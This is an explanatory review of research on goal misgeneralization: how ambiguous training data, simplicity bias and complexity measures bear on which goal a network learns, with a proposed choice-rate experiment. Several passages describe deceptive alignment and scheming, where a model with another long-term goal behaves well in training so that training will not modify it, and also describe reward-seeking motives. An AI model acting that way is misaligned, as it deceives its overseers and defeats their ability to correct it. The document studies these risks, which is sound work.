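# Experiments on which goal a network learns when training data fit several goals of different complexity

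## What is the question these experiments try to answer?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets them. In supervised learning, a program shows the network labelled examples, measures how far its outputs are from the labels, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This method is called gradient descent, and a training run repeats the step thousands or millions of times. In reinforcement learning, the network controls an agent that acts in an environment. The designers supply a reward function that scores what happens, and training updates the parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

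A network's training score depends only on its behaviour in situations that occur during training. Two networks that behave the same way in those situations get the same score, even if they would behave differently elsewhere. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate this with a maze in which every door is red and the agent earns reward for reaching a door. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would earn the same reward in training, but they would go to different places in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors.

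Researchers have begun to design training data that fit two goals equally well, one simpler than the other. They train many networks on these data from different random starting points, then test each network in a situation where the two goals require different behaviour. A goal's choice rate is the share of networks that follow it in this test. The researchers want to know whether networks learn the simpler goal, how reliably they do so, and how much simpler that goal has to be.

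### Inductive bias and the prior over goals

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it reach one solution rather than others that fit the training data equally well. The network's architecture, the random starting values, the update procedure and any penalty on large weights all contribute to it.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher and a co-author of the 2019 paper, gives a standard example in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). A classifier is trained to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, then tested with the colours swapped. It could have learned to sort by colour or by shape, and Hubinger reports that it always sorts by colour. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports a different result for agents trained to reach an object of one colour and shape in a maze. When the agents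 were offered pairs of other objects, shape generally guided their choices more than colour did. The tasks and networks differ, so both results can be right, but without an experiment it would be hard to guess which feature a given network will use.

Bayesian statistics offers a compact way to write the problem down. Let D be the training data and g₁ and g₂ two goals. Then

P(g₁ | D) / P(g₂ | D) = [P(D | g₁) / P(D | g₂)] × [P(g₁) / P(g₂)].

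The last factor comes from the prior over goals, which is the probability that training yields each goal before the training data are taken into account. If both goals fit the data equally well, the middle factor equals 1 and the prior alone determines which goal is more likely. Gradient descent is not literally Bayesian inference, and how closely the two match is an empirical question. But the equation shows why ambiguous data are useful for measuring the bias of training, since such data favor neither goal.

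### Ambiguous training data

Loosely, training data are ambiguous when two or more goals prescribe the same best actions on all of them. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give an exact version. Their paper concerns how to train an AI system to report honestly what it knows, but the definition is general. A policy is a mapping from what an agent observes to what it does, and a policy is optimal for an objective if no other policy has a higher expected score on it. Take an environment, a set S of distributions from which training situations come, and two objectives U and Ũ. The environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if, for every distribution σ in S,

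{policies optimal for U under σ} = {policies optimal for Ũ under σ}.

The equality requires the two sets of optimal policies to match exactly. If even one policy were optimal for Ũ but not for U, training on U could in principle penalise it.

For example, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a small gridworld called Cheese on a Dish in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A mouse moves through a maze containing a piece of cheese and a dish. One goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the other gives the same reward for reaching the dish. While the cheese sits on the dish, every best route to one is a best route to the other, so the two goals have the same optimal policies. A maze with the cheese and dish on different squares is a distinguishing test, meaning a situation absent from training in which the competing goals prescribe different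 behaviour.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a looser, one-sided condition, which requires only that every policy optimal for the unintended goal also be optimal for the intended one. This is enough to leave training with no signal against the unintended goal. They also prove that if mazes that distinguish the two goals make up a small enough share of training, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere still comes within a small margin of the best possible average reward. Training that stops at nearly optimal reward can therefore stop with such an agent, even though the ambiguity is imperfect.

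An agent that competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those in training is usually said to show goal misgeneralization. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an environment is ambiguous between two objectives that diverge badly elsewhere, and the training method may output any agent that performs optimally in training, then the method may output one that misgeneralizes. Their example is an agent trained on a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the data fit two goals equally well: judging whether the code is correct and predicting what the engineer would say. These goals lead to different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot.

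That theorem establishes only what may happen when a training method is indifferent between agents that do equally well. It does not establish how often training produces each one. Real training methods have inductive biases, so they are not indifferent. The theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues has the same limit. As they point out, it characterises the possibility of goal misgeneralization without modelling inductive bias. Finding out how often goal misgeneralization happens requires either a theory or a measurement of that bias.

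### Rules and goals

Much of the available evidence comes from classifiers, which do not have goals in any interesting sense. A classifier learns a rule for assigning labels to inputs, such as sorting pictures into "cheese" and "no cheese", but the rule does not steer towards anything. A goal is what an agent's behaviour steers towards across situations, including ones absent from training. For example, an agent with the goal of reaching cheese will go left or right depending on the maze, and will walk around a wall it has never met before.

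Agents can also do fairly well by following something closer to a rule than a goal. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a mouse on an open grid where the cheese was often in the top-left corner but could be anywhere. Early in training, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, regardless of where it or the cheese was. This habit finds the cheese fairly often, but it isn't a desire for cheese, and it is doubtful whether it counts as a goal of reaching the corner. Later in training, the mouse headed straight for the cheese.

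Researchers can check which of the two an experiment has produced. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind the CoinRun demonstration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) compared two explanations of an agent's movements in a gridworld. Either the agent is heading for a particular square, or it is a mere device that turns inputs into moves. The comparison classified a policy as goal-directed if it always reached the goal, or if it reliably walked to the place where the goal had been during training. It classified a policy that failed to navigate in new layouts as a device.

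This is a behavioural notion of a goal, and Hubinger and colleagues use a stricter one. They are mainly concerned with a network that internally searches over possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective. They warn that behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether a system has such an objective, since one can describe even a bottle cap as pursuing the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

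Researchers use rules as stand-ins for goals because small classifiers take little compute to train in large numbers, and because it is far easier to write down two rules of known complexity than two goals. They must then infer how agents acquire goals from how networks come to learn one rule rather than another.

### The simplicity argument

Complexity matters to AI safety because of an argument that runs roughly as follows.

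1. Many different goals would earn full reward on the training data.
2. Among solutions that earn the same reward, training favours simple ones.
3. Some of the unintended goals that earn full reward are simpler than the intended goal.
4. So training tends to produce agents with unintended goals.

The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues contains every part of this argument. It supports the claim that many goals earn full reward by pointing out that a training environment rarely contains enough information to single out one objective, and that each objective it fails to exclude is another way for the agent to go wrong. The paper also gives a subtler example. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward is for the lamp. An agent that maximises button presses then behaves the same way as one that maximises lamplight. The timing of the reward shows that it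 comes from the lamp, so the data contain some information about which goal is rewarded, but training can't use it to choose between the two agents because it selects them by their behaviour.

Experiments can most directly test the claim that training favours simple solutions. Hubinger and colleagues expect almost any training method to have a simplicity bias, an inductive bias towards solutions that are simpler by some measure. This bias may come from the architecture, the network's limited capacity, or explicit penalties on the weights. It may even exist before training. Carlsmith (2023), in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, relays the suggestion that random starting parameters are more likely to produce simpler functions, though he says that he has not looked into it in depth.

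Elliott and colleagues supply a theory for the reinforcement-learning case. It describes an idealised Bayesian learner, which will favour a simpler policy over a better-performing one when

δλ > (n / log n) × δG.

Here n is the number of training samples, δG is the difference in regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward), and δλ is the difference in complexity, measured from the geometry of the reward landscape around each policy. As n grows, a real difference in reward eventually outweighs simplicity. But on perfectly ambiguous data δG is zero, so the inequality holds for every n, and more data of the same kind will never shift the preference away from the simpler policy.

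Whether gradient descent resembles this idealised learner is a separate question. The gridworld results give the theory some support. Across 25 runs, the average complexity estimate rose from about 28 in the first phase of training to 126 in the second and 329 in the third, while regret fell. This is evidence that agents pass through simple policies on the way to better ones, but it is weaker evidence about which of two equally good policies they end up with.

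Another claim is that some unintended goals are simpler than the intended ones. Hubinger and colleagues argue that many more unintended objectives than intended ones fit the training data, so the simplest unintended objective is likely to be simpler than any intended one. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness. A brain that aimed at fitness directly would have needed an inborn model of DNA, whereas food and pain are easy to specify in terms of the senses.

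Even if training favours simple networks, the argument doesn't yet show that it favours simple goals, because a network with a simple goal might need complicated machinery elsewhere. In a 2022 talk, Hubinger fills this gap by assuming that a capable model has three parts: a model of the world, a procedure for finding actions that achieve things, and an objective. On this picture, any model that performs well on demanding tasks needs much the same first two parts, so such models differ in complexity almost entirely because of their objectives. Hubinger doubts that real networks divide so neatly and treats the picture as a useful simplification, but much of the argument depends on it.

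The ambiguity also has a different source in the talk. In the red-door maze, the designers could remove it by painting some doors blue. Hubinger now assumes training so varied that a model must understand exactly what the designers want in order to do well. He argues that ambiguity remains even then because of deceptive alignment, in which a model with some other long-term goal behaves well in training so that training will not modify it. Almost any long-term goal then earns full reward. A model with the intended goal built in must contain a full description of that goal, which grows with the complexity of what the designers want, while a deceptive model needs only the simplest long-term goal available. The argument is therefore weaker when the intended goal is simple, as Hubinger says it might be for text prediction.

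Hubinger also acknowledged that simplicity may not be the only factor. A deceptive model has to work out each time that behaving well serves its goals, so a bias towards fast computation would make deception less likely. The simplicity argument also assumes low path dependence, meaning that the order and details of training make little difference to the final model. Hubinger leaned only slightly towards thinking that this assumption holds, and said that nobody understands inductive biases very well.

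*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes a more recent version of the same problem. It identifies several kinds of motivation that would do about equally well under reinforcement learning: reward-seeking (aiming at whatever the grader rewards), scheming for some long-term end, and a patchwork of narrower drives. Which one the network learns depends on an implicit prior, and different candidate priors favour different motivations. A prior for simplicity might favour reward-seeking and scheming, because one general motive covers every context, while a prior for speed might favour the patchwork. Critics reject parts of the simplicity argument outright, and even its sympathisers don't agree on how strong the bias towards simplicity is.

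### From argument to experiment

In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019), a list of projects that he called mostly a brain dump, Hubinger proposed a way to test which goal a network learns. Under the heading "objective unidentifiability", he suggests training a reinforcement-learning agent in an environment with several simple, obvious objectives that would explain the reward equally well. The researcher then tests the agent in environments where those objectives diverge, records which one it follows, and looks for cases where it competently pursues a stand-in for the true reward but scores badly on the reward itself. Hubinger thought the agent might need a built-in component that solves optimization problems, since a network that cannot plan may just flounder in a new environment, which would not show what goal it had learned.

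He argued that knowing which stand-ins agents tend to adopt would help researchers predict the most likely failures and steer training away from them. He also argued that a clear demonstration would help persuade people that the problem is real. As an extension, he suggested in one sentence changing the model's inductive biases or capacity to see whether the agent adopts different stand-ins.

A single demonstration may be trivial, because if a researcher makes two rewards identical in training, it is unsurprising that some agent follows the wrong one. The extension makes the proposal more informative, as does measuring the complexity of each goal beforehand, a step missing from Hubinger's short sketch. The researcher can then guarantee by construction that both goals earn full reward and that one is simpler by a known amount. The only premise of the argument left open is that training favours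 simple solutions, and the choice rate is direct evidence about that premise.

The experiments can also measure how strong the bias toward simpler goals is. Suppose the prior probability of a goal halves with every extra bit needed to describe it, as in a textbook simplicity prior. If two goals differ by Δ bits, the simpler one should then have a choice rate of 1 / (1 + 2^−Δ), which is two thirds for a gap of one bit, about 89% for three bits, and 99.9% for ten. If complexity made no difference, the rate would stay near one half at every gap, provided nothing else favoured either goal. If the bias has the textbook strength, designers could almost never rely on ambiguous data to produce a complex goal. If the choice rate rises much more slowly with the gap, or if the relationship changes with the network's architecture or size, the simplicity argument needs a different premise for each kind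 of system.

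## How can the complexity of a goal be measured?

Researchers need a measure of complexity to say that one goal is simpler than another. The field has several, and most build on the idea that a complex thing takes a long message to describe.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of language

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. The program has to run on some universal machine U, a computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, so the definition reads

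K_U(x) = min { length of p : U prints x when it runs p }.

A million zeros have low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A record of a million coin flips almost always has a complexity close to a million bits, because the program has to contain the record. Under this definition, the complexity of a goal is the length of the shortest program that takes a situation as input and returns its score under that goal. No algorithm can compute K_U for every string, because some candidate programs never stop and no general test can identify them all. But the length of any program that prints the string or computes the goal's scores is an upper limit on the complexity.

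The answer depends on U, or equivalently on the programming language. Given an interpreter for language A written in language B, any program in A becomes a program in B once the interpreter stands in front of it. Hence

K_B(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c,

where c is the length of the interpreter and does not depend on x. This result, the invariance theorem, is the usual reason for treating Kolmogorov complexity as objective. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains how little it guarantees about a single object. If one fixes two languages and then looks at longer and longer strings, the difference per symbol shrinks to nothing. If one fixes the string and then chooses the languages, the difference "can be literally anything".

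Goals such as "reach the cheese" are short, so the constant can easily exceed the difference in their lengths. If one goal takes 20 bits in language A and another takes 25, and an interpreter in either direction takes 1,000 bits, the theorem allows either goal to be shorter in language B by hundreds of bits. Under the textbook prior described earlier, which halves a goal's probability with every extra bit, 97% of networks learn the first goal if it is five bits shorter, and 3% do if it is five bits longer. Carlsmith similarly complains that people who make simplicity arguments in AI safety often set the constant aside without showing that it is harmless in the case at hand.

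The goals "go to the red object" and "go to the cross" are equally complex in a language that has one word for "red" and one for "cross". In a language whose basic operations act on pixels, the first goal is simpler. Red can be defined by a minimum for the pixel's red value and maximums for its green and blue values, and these three 8-bit numbers take 24 bits. A cross needs a template, which takes 49 bits if it is black and white and seven by seven pixels, plus instructions for sliding it across the image and counting matches. The colour goal is therefore simpler by at least 25 bits. Under the textbook prior, which halves a goal's probability for each extra bit, only about one network in 34 million would learn to seek the cross.

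A programmer could shorten the template to "middle row or middle column", but how much that saves again depends on which operations the language offers. In a language built from edges and line crossings, a cross might be a single symbol, while redness might take a long definition. Brown and Young's maze agents generally relied more on shape than on colour, so the pixel language may not be the natural one for a network just because the network receives pixels. A useful language would have to reflect what is easy for a particular network to compute, which cannot be determined from the input format.

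### Code length from a training run

One way around the problem is to use the network itself as the language. The older method, a two-part code, adds the bits needed to describe the network's weights to the bits needed to describe the training labels with the help of the network's predictions. For a network with millions of weights, the total depends heavily on the code and numerical precision chosen to describe them. Prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential") avoids describing the weights.

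*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains the method with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the same untrained network, training procedure and inputs. Only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

1. Alice sends the first batch of labels, using the untrained network's predictions as the code. A label to which the network gives probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits, so a fifty-fifty guess costs one bit.
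2. Alice and Bob each train their network on that batch. Their networks remain identical.
3. Alice sends the next batch, using the updated network's predictions. Labels that the network now predicts well cost very little.
4. They repeat this until Bob has every label. Bob then has the same final network as Alice, although she never sent him a weight.

The total is the prequential code length. Some of it pays for noise that even the final network cannot predict, so researchers subtract what the labels would have cost under the final network. If pᵢ is the network trained on the labels before the i-th, and p_N is the final one, the complexity of what the network learned is roughly

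Σᵢ [ log₂ 1/pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log₂ 1/p_N(yᵢ | xᵢ) ].

The complexity of a rule can be measured as the area between the network's learning curve and the curve's final level, on a graph of loss against number of examples. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples. Suppose the network guesses the first 100 labels, with a loss of one bit each, then has a loss of half a bit on each of the next 100 and none after that. The rule's complexity is then 150 bits. If the network is still guessing after 2,000 labels, the rule's complexity is at least 2,000 bits.

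In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), Blier and Ollivier used prequential coding to compress the labels of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to 4.10 kilobits, about 2% of their uncompressed length. To measure the complexity of one rule rather than a whole dataset, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, randomly shuffled every other feature of the inputs, so that only the feature of interest predicted the label. They compared the colour of a digit with its shape this way. Retraining after every label would have taken too long, so they retrained from scratch at dataset sizes that grew exponentially and used each network to encode the whole next block. Even so, the computation required limited them to small networks and images of 32 by 32 pixels.

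It isn't obvious that the leftover bits measure the model, because Alice uses all her bits to encode labels and none to encode weights. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls the estimate useful but not rigorous. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) have since proved a version of the claim in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. When the network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected leftover is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. But the theorem uses a particular code, which gives short descriptions to the weights that this training procedure often produces.

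That condition matters for the simplicity argument because if "simple" just means "what training tends to produce", then training favours simple solutions by definition. Carlsmith calls this sense "trivial simplicity" and warns against slipping into it. Experimenters can avoid this circularity by measuring each rule on its own, then testing which rule a network follows when both fit the data. The network may not follow the rule it learns faster in isolation, so the measurement doesn't settle the result in advance.

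The measured complexity of a rule also depends on the learner. Donoway and colleagues note that a different training algorithm can give a different code length on the same data and starting weights. According to *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024), the prequential code length bounds the Kolmogorov complexity of the data only after the length of a description of the learner is added. This added length does not affect the difference between two rules' code lengths when the same learner is used for both.

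Researchers also differ over what to subtract. Yang and colleagues subtract the final network's loss on the training labels, whereas Donoway and colleagues subtract its loss on fresh examples. The results agree when the network learns a rule perfectly. If the network memorises random labels, however, the first method counts all the memorising as complexity, while the second gives a value near zero because nothing the network learned carries over to new data.

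### Parities, truth tables and linear pieces

Other measures apply to a rule directly, without training anything. They work for rules that researchers build to order. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, uses parity functions, in which the input is a string of d bits and a hidden string h marks half of the positions. The label is

g(x) = (h₁x₁ + h₂x₂ + … + h_d x_d) mod 2,

that is, whether the marked positions hold an odd number of ones. Complexity here is just d. This is close to a description length, because describing the rule comes down to saying which positions count. With 10 bits there are 252 ways to mark half of them, so naming one takes about 8 bits; with 20 bits there are 184,756, and naming one takes about 17.5.

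Another way to measure the complexity of a rule with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output is to write out its truth table and see how well it compresses. A rule with seven inputs has 128 possible input combinations, so listing its outputs in a fixed order gives a 128-bit string. Researchers often use Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from the family of algorithms behind Zip files. *Model selection in hybrid quantum neural networks* (2026) describes the measure as counting the entries in the dictionary of patterns needed to describe the string, so repetitive strings score low. The method is fast and requires no training, but the table doubles in length with every added input, and for black-and-white images of 32 by 32 pixels it would have 2¹⁰²⁴ entries.

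For numerical inputs, a goal's complexity can be measured as the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that classifies as well as the rule allows. Paren traces this geometric measure to Shah and colleagues (2020). A label that depends on whether a number exceeds a cut-off needs one piece, and a label that depends on whether it lies between two cut-offs needs two. This count is hard to obtain outside toy data.

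These measures can disagree sharply. For example, a 20-bit parity with 10 marked positions takes only 17.5 bits to describe. Its truth table has over a million entries, but each doubling of the table repeats at most two blocks that already occur in it, so a compressor that can copy earlier blocks needs only about 40 copies. Ten parallel cuts separate the two labels. The rule is fairly simple by all of these standards, and someone who knew that it was a parity could find the marked positions by algebra from a few dozen examples. It is much harder to learn by gradient descent, because the parity of any smaller subset of the marked positions is uncorrelated with the label, so a half-right solution predicts the label no better than chance. In the earlier work that Paren reviews, the number of training steps rises steeply with the number of marked positions. The prequential code length of this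 rule would be far above 17.5 bits.

### Availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) instead consider a feature's availability, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input and use it. They distinguish this from the feature's predictivity, which is how often the feature gives the right label on the training data. For a numerical feature z whose sign indicates the label y, predictivity is the probability that y = sign(z).

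They vary availability in two ways. Amplification multiplies a feature by a constant before mixing it into the input, and nesting passes it through layers of a random network, which the learner has to undo. Nesting makes the rule longer to describe, since a description that starts from the raw input must include how to undo those layers. Amplification leaves the rule's length unchanged, because the cut-off is still zero however large the numbers are. Yet when both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the amplified one. Similarly, when the colours of a circle and a square in a picture carried the two features, a standard image classifier relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels. So two rules of identical description length can differ in availability, and an experimenter who draws the red objects slightly larger than the crosses may end up measuring the effect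 of size.

Researchers have not agreed on a formula for availability. On real data, it is hard to separate from predictivity, because a network learns a feature faster when the feature predicts the label better. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a feature's measured availability rose with its correlation with the correct label, and that the measure could miss a feature that the network learned later than another. When the training data are ambiguous, both rules predict the labels equally well, so differences in predictivity don't distort the measurement.

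Paren lists several more candidate measures, including low frequency, the number of parameters a model needs to learn the feature, and how well a linear readout can recover the feature from an untrained network. Paren expects all of them to be highly correlated in practice, except on carefully constructed functions. This is plausible for natural data, but experiments on ambiguous data depend on such functions. A result that holds for one measure in these experiments may therefore fail for another, so a careful experimenter would report at least two.

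### The complexity of a goal and of its policy

All of these measures were made for rules, and goals add a complication. If a mouse is on one square of an open 100-square grid and cheese is on another, there are 9,900 possible situations and four possible moves, so a table listing the right move for each situation takes 19,800 bits. On a grid of 10,000 squares, the table takes about 200 million bits, but the goal "reach the cheese" is just as short as before.

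A table is a wasteful way to write a policy. A short program can combine the goal with a general procedure for finding routes, and it works for a grid of any size. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so by that measure the policy is hardly more complex than the goal. A network, however, has only a limited amount of computation for each move. In chess, a few lines of code can recognise checkmate, and exhaustive search would in principle turn them into perfect play, but no computer could finish the search. Networks that play well instead store millions of learned numbers.

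Two goals of equal length can therefore require policies of very different complexity. An agent that wants to reach the top-left corner of an open grid can always move up or left, while an agent that wants the cheese has to locate it. Elliott and colleagues estimate the complexity of policies. Prequential coding would also measure policy complexity if one applied it to an agent, because the natural labels to send are an expert's moves. If training favours simple policies, a short description does not make a goal more likely to be learned when achieving the goal requires a complex policy.

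In his three-part picture, Hubinger avoids this difficulty by assuming that capable models differ only in their goals. Carlsmith doubts that this holds for a schemer (a deceptively aligned model), because the reasoning needed for deception may take up extra parameters.

### Pointing at a concept

For large models, Carlsmith distinguishes two notions of simplicity that are often conflated in the debate. "Re-writing simplicity" is the length of the program one would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. This length still depends on the language, and the definition assumes that the network implements something more compact than its own weights. "Parameter simplicity" depends on how many parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. This notion is vaguer, since nobody has said exactly how to count those parameters. But it gives a reason why training would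 favor simpler goals, which is that the network can use the parameters left over for other things that raise the reward.

On this view, the relevant measure is how many parameters a simpler goal would save. Carlsmith roughly estimates this by supposing that at most 1% of a trillion-parameter model represents concepts as complex as honesty, and that the model has at least 10,000 of them. Honesty then takes up at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs a concept of honesty to predict what its trainers want. Every capable model therefore already has the concept, and a goal adds only the parameters needed to point to it.

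It isn't clear why a pointer to a complex concept should be longer than a pointer to a simple one. Carlsmith imagines a database in which simpler concepts come first, with "pleasure" at position 15 and the Japanese aesthetic ideal of wabi-sabi at position 125,355. The first address takes 4 bits and the second takes 17. This ordering would support the simplicity argument, because the simplest goals would have the shortest addresses, but Carlsmith does not rely on it.

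He bounds the difference by supposing that the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts (about a million billion) that could serve as goals. Each concept can have its own 50-bit string, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits per concept on average. If the simplest goal that earns full reward without scheming has a pointer of about average length, and each bit takes one parameter, then pointing to that goal needs at most 50 more parameters than pointing to the simplest schemer's goal. In a trillion-parameter model, 50 parameters are one part in 20 billion. The arithmetic agrees with a toy case in Donoway and colleagues, where a learner that already holds m equally likely rules needs log₂ m bits of information to select one.

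The bound rests on several assumptions:

- **The intended goal has an average pointer.** A code can give one concept a single bit and still fit all the others into 51 bits each, which produces the full 50-bit gap. But a code can also give some concepts pointers much longer than average, and the intended goal might be among them. It might also combine several concepts. "Be helpful, harmless and honest" would take three pointers, or about 150 bits, plus whatever joins them together.
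- **One bit takes one parameter.** This looks generous, if anything. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites estimates that a language model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter under ideal training, and perhaps 3.6. At those rates 50 bits would need only 14 to 25 parameters. But those estimates concern stored facts, and connecting a concept to a model's motivations may work differently.
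- **The concept exists before the goal forms.** If a model acquires its goals early in training, before it has a usable concept of honesty, it can't point at that concept. Small networks trained from scratch are in this position throughout, so experiments on them measure the cost of representing a feature rather than of pointing at one. Pretraining should change the ranking. Marty and colleagues suggest that it lowers the cost of complex solutions, because the network has absorbed some of the relevant structure beforehand.

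Even if all of these hold, the bound limits only the number of bits, not how much each bit matters. If training favours simplicity because spare parameters are useful, 50 parameters in a trillion will make almost no difference. Under the textbook prior, 50 bits mean odds of about a million billion to one, and even the 13 bits between "pleasure" and "wabi-sabi" mean odds of 8,192 to one. So Carlsmith's conclusion that the advantage is probably very small depends on his account of why training favours simplicity. Measuring how often networks learn the simpler goal at known gaps in complexity gives direct evidence on that question, at least for small networks.

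### Simplicity and Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations when several fit the evidence, and researchers often describe the simplicity bias of neural networks as an instance of it. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that this description is too strong. The form of the razor found in classical learning theory applies to whole classes of models. If the class that a learner chooses from has low capacity, meaning that it cannot fit arbitrary labels, then a theorem guarantees that error on the training data is probably close to error on new data. The individual models need not be simple, so the guarantee also holds for a small class of very complicated functions.

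Recent explanations of deep learning appeal to the simplicity of the individual model that training produces, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem about individual models. Some bounds apply to single compressed models, but they are tight only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions in a code chosen beforehand. Counting parameters does not help either, because the class of functions sin(αx) has only one parameter, α, but unlimited capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that calling a learner's preference "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar methodological principle.

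The criticism is aimed at explanations of why networks predict well, but it also applies to goals. Sterkenburg notes that any predictor favours short descriptions under some code. So the claim that training favours simple goals has no content until someone specifies the code, and an experimenter who picks the code after seeing the results can always make the claim true. Mingard and colleagues (2025) used a specific measure, Lempel-Ziv complexity, and found that when they drew a network's weights at random, the probability of getting a given truth table fell roughly as 2 to the power of minus its complexity. Sterkenburg accepts that this result is interesting and possibly significant, and objects only to treating Lempel-Ziv complexity as a stand-in for some universal measure of simplicity.

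There is also reason to doubt that a simplicity bias in prediction would extend to goals. A preference for simple hypotheses may help a network predict because patterns in the world tend to be simple. But Carlsmith observes that this explanation doesn't carry over easily to goals, because there is no true goal that a simpler guess would be more likely to match (setting aside some views on which morality is objective).

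## How should such an experiment be designed?

The experiment in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) is a good template for classifiers. It uses computer-drawn images of objects that vary in colour, shape, size and orientation. With three colours and three shapes, the possible combinations form a grid of nine cells. The training set contains only the diagonal, for example red squares, green ellipses and blue triangles, so a network can label every training image correctly by colour or by shape. Images from the other six cells can then be used to test which feature it learned. A network that learned colour will give a red triangle the same label as the red squares, while one that learned shape will give it the same label as the blue triangles.

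Their score for a cue is the network's accuracy over all nine cells when the correct labels follow that cue. A network that sorts purely by colour scores 100% for colour and 33% for shape, because the two cues agree in the three diagonal cells. A shape score of 33% therefore means the network does not use shape.

### The steps

The same layout works for goals. Suppose a maze contains two tiles, each with a left strip and a right strip of black and white squares. One goal is to reach a tile whose left strip has an odd number of black squares in certain positions, which is a parity rule like Paren's. The other goal is to reach a tile whose right strip satisfies a longer parity rule. Finding a route to a tile is equally hard under both goals, so the policies differ only in how the agent recognises its target. This mostly avoids the problem that goals of similar length can need policies of very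 different complexity.

The experiment then runs as follows.

1. Choose the two goals and measure the complexity of each, before training any network on both.
2. Build training mazes in which one tile satisfies both goals and the other satisfies neither.
3. Set aside test mazes in which each tile satisfies one goal. No network trains on these.
4. Train many networks that differ only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the particular training mazes.
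5. Run every network on the same test mazes. Report the share that follows each goal, and the share that follows neither.

The last step should count each trained network as one observation. Testing an agent on a thousand mazes can establish very precisely what that agent pursues, but it still shows only one result of training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues grade how informative a test maze is by a constant C. In a C-distinguishing maze, at least one policy that is optimal for the unintended goal scores more than C below the best possible score on the intended goal. A particular agent may still take a route that fits both goals, because the definition requires only that one such policy exist. In a choice-rate experiment, the tiles should be far apart, and no efficient route to one should cross the other.

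### Controls

Both goals must have the same predictivity, which here means that each strip identifies the rewarded tile in every training maze. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) shows how much this can affect the outcome. Agents trained by reinforcement learning came to call a tool because of a superficial cue in the prompt, whether or not the task needed the tool. The habit weakened as the correlation between cue and task fell, and it largely disappeared below about 80%. If one strip were right in every maze and the other in only three quarters of them, that difference could easily hide any effect of complexity. The habit also depended on how well the cue's meaning matched the tool, so an experiment on language models has to balance the wording of its goals too.

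Each goal also needs its own training run, in which only that goal predicts the reward. If networks can't learn the complex goal even then, their failure to choose it isn't evidence that they prefer a simpler one. Scimeca and colleagues ran into this problem with orientation. They estimated a cue's complexity as the number of parameters a network needs to label the training images with less than 1% error. Colour took 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, but even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. A network that sorts by colour and ignores orientation may do so because it can't use orientation well.

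Separate runs also show how long each goal takes to learn. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019), networks trained on abstract symbols alone needed far more passes through the data than networks trained on any other cue, all of which needed fewer than 100. When a symbol and a lower-level cue were both present, the networks favoured the lower-level one. If training stops after a fixed number of steps, the network may therefore not have had time to learn the slower goal. Paren found that Transformers trained for 10,000 steps sometimes did worse with *more* distinct examples, because they were still learning when training stopped. It is safer to train until accuracy or reward reaches a set level, and to record the choice rate throughout training.

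Experimenters should swap surface features between the goals. In half of the runs, the simple rule should apply to the right strip instead of the left, because a feature's position in the input can reverse the result. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) describes networks trained on data with one linear and one non-linear feature. When the linear feature lay along a direction of the input space that suited the architecture, the networks always used it. When it lay along an unfavourable direction, they learned the non-linear feature, contrary to what a simplicity bias would predict. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) guard against one form of this problem by applying a random rotation to their synthetic data, so that no feature lines up with a single input axis.

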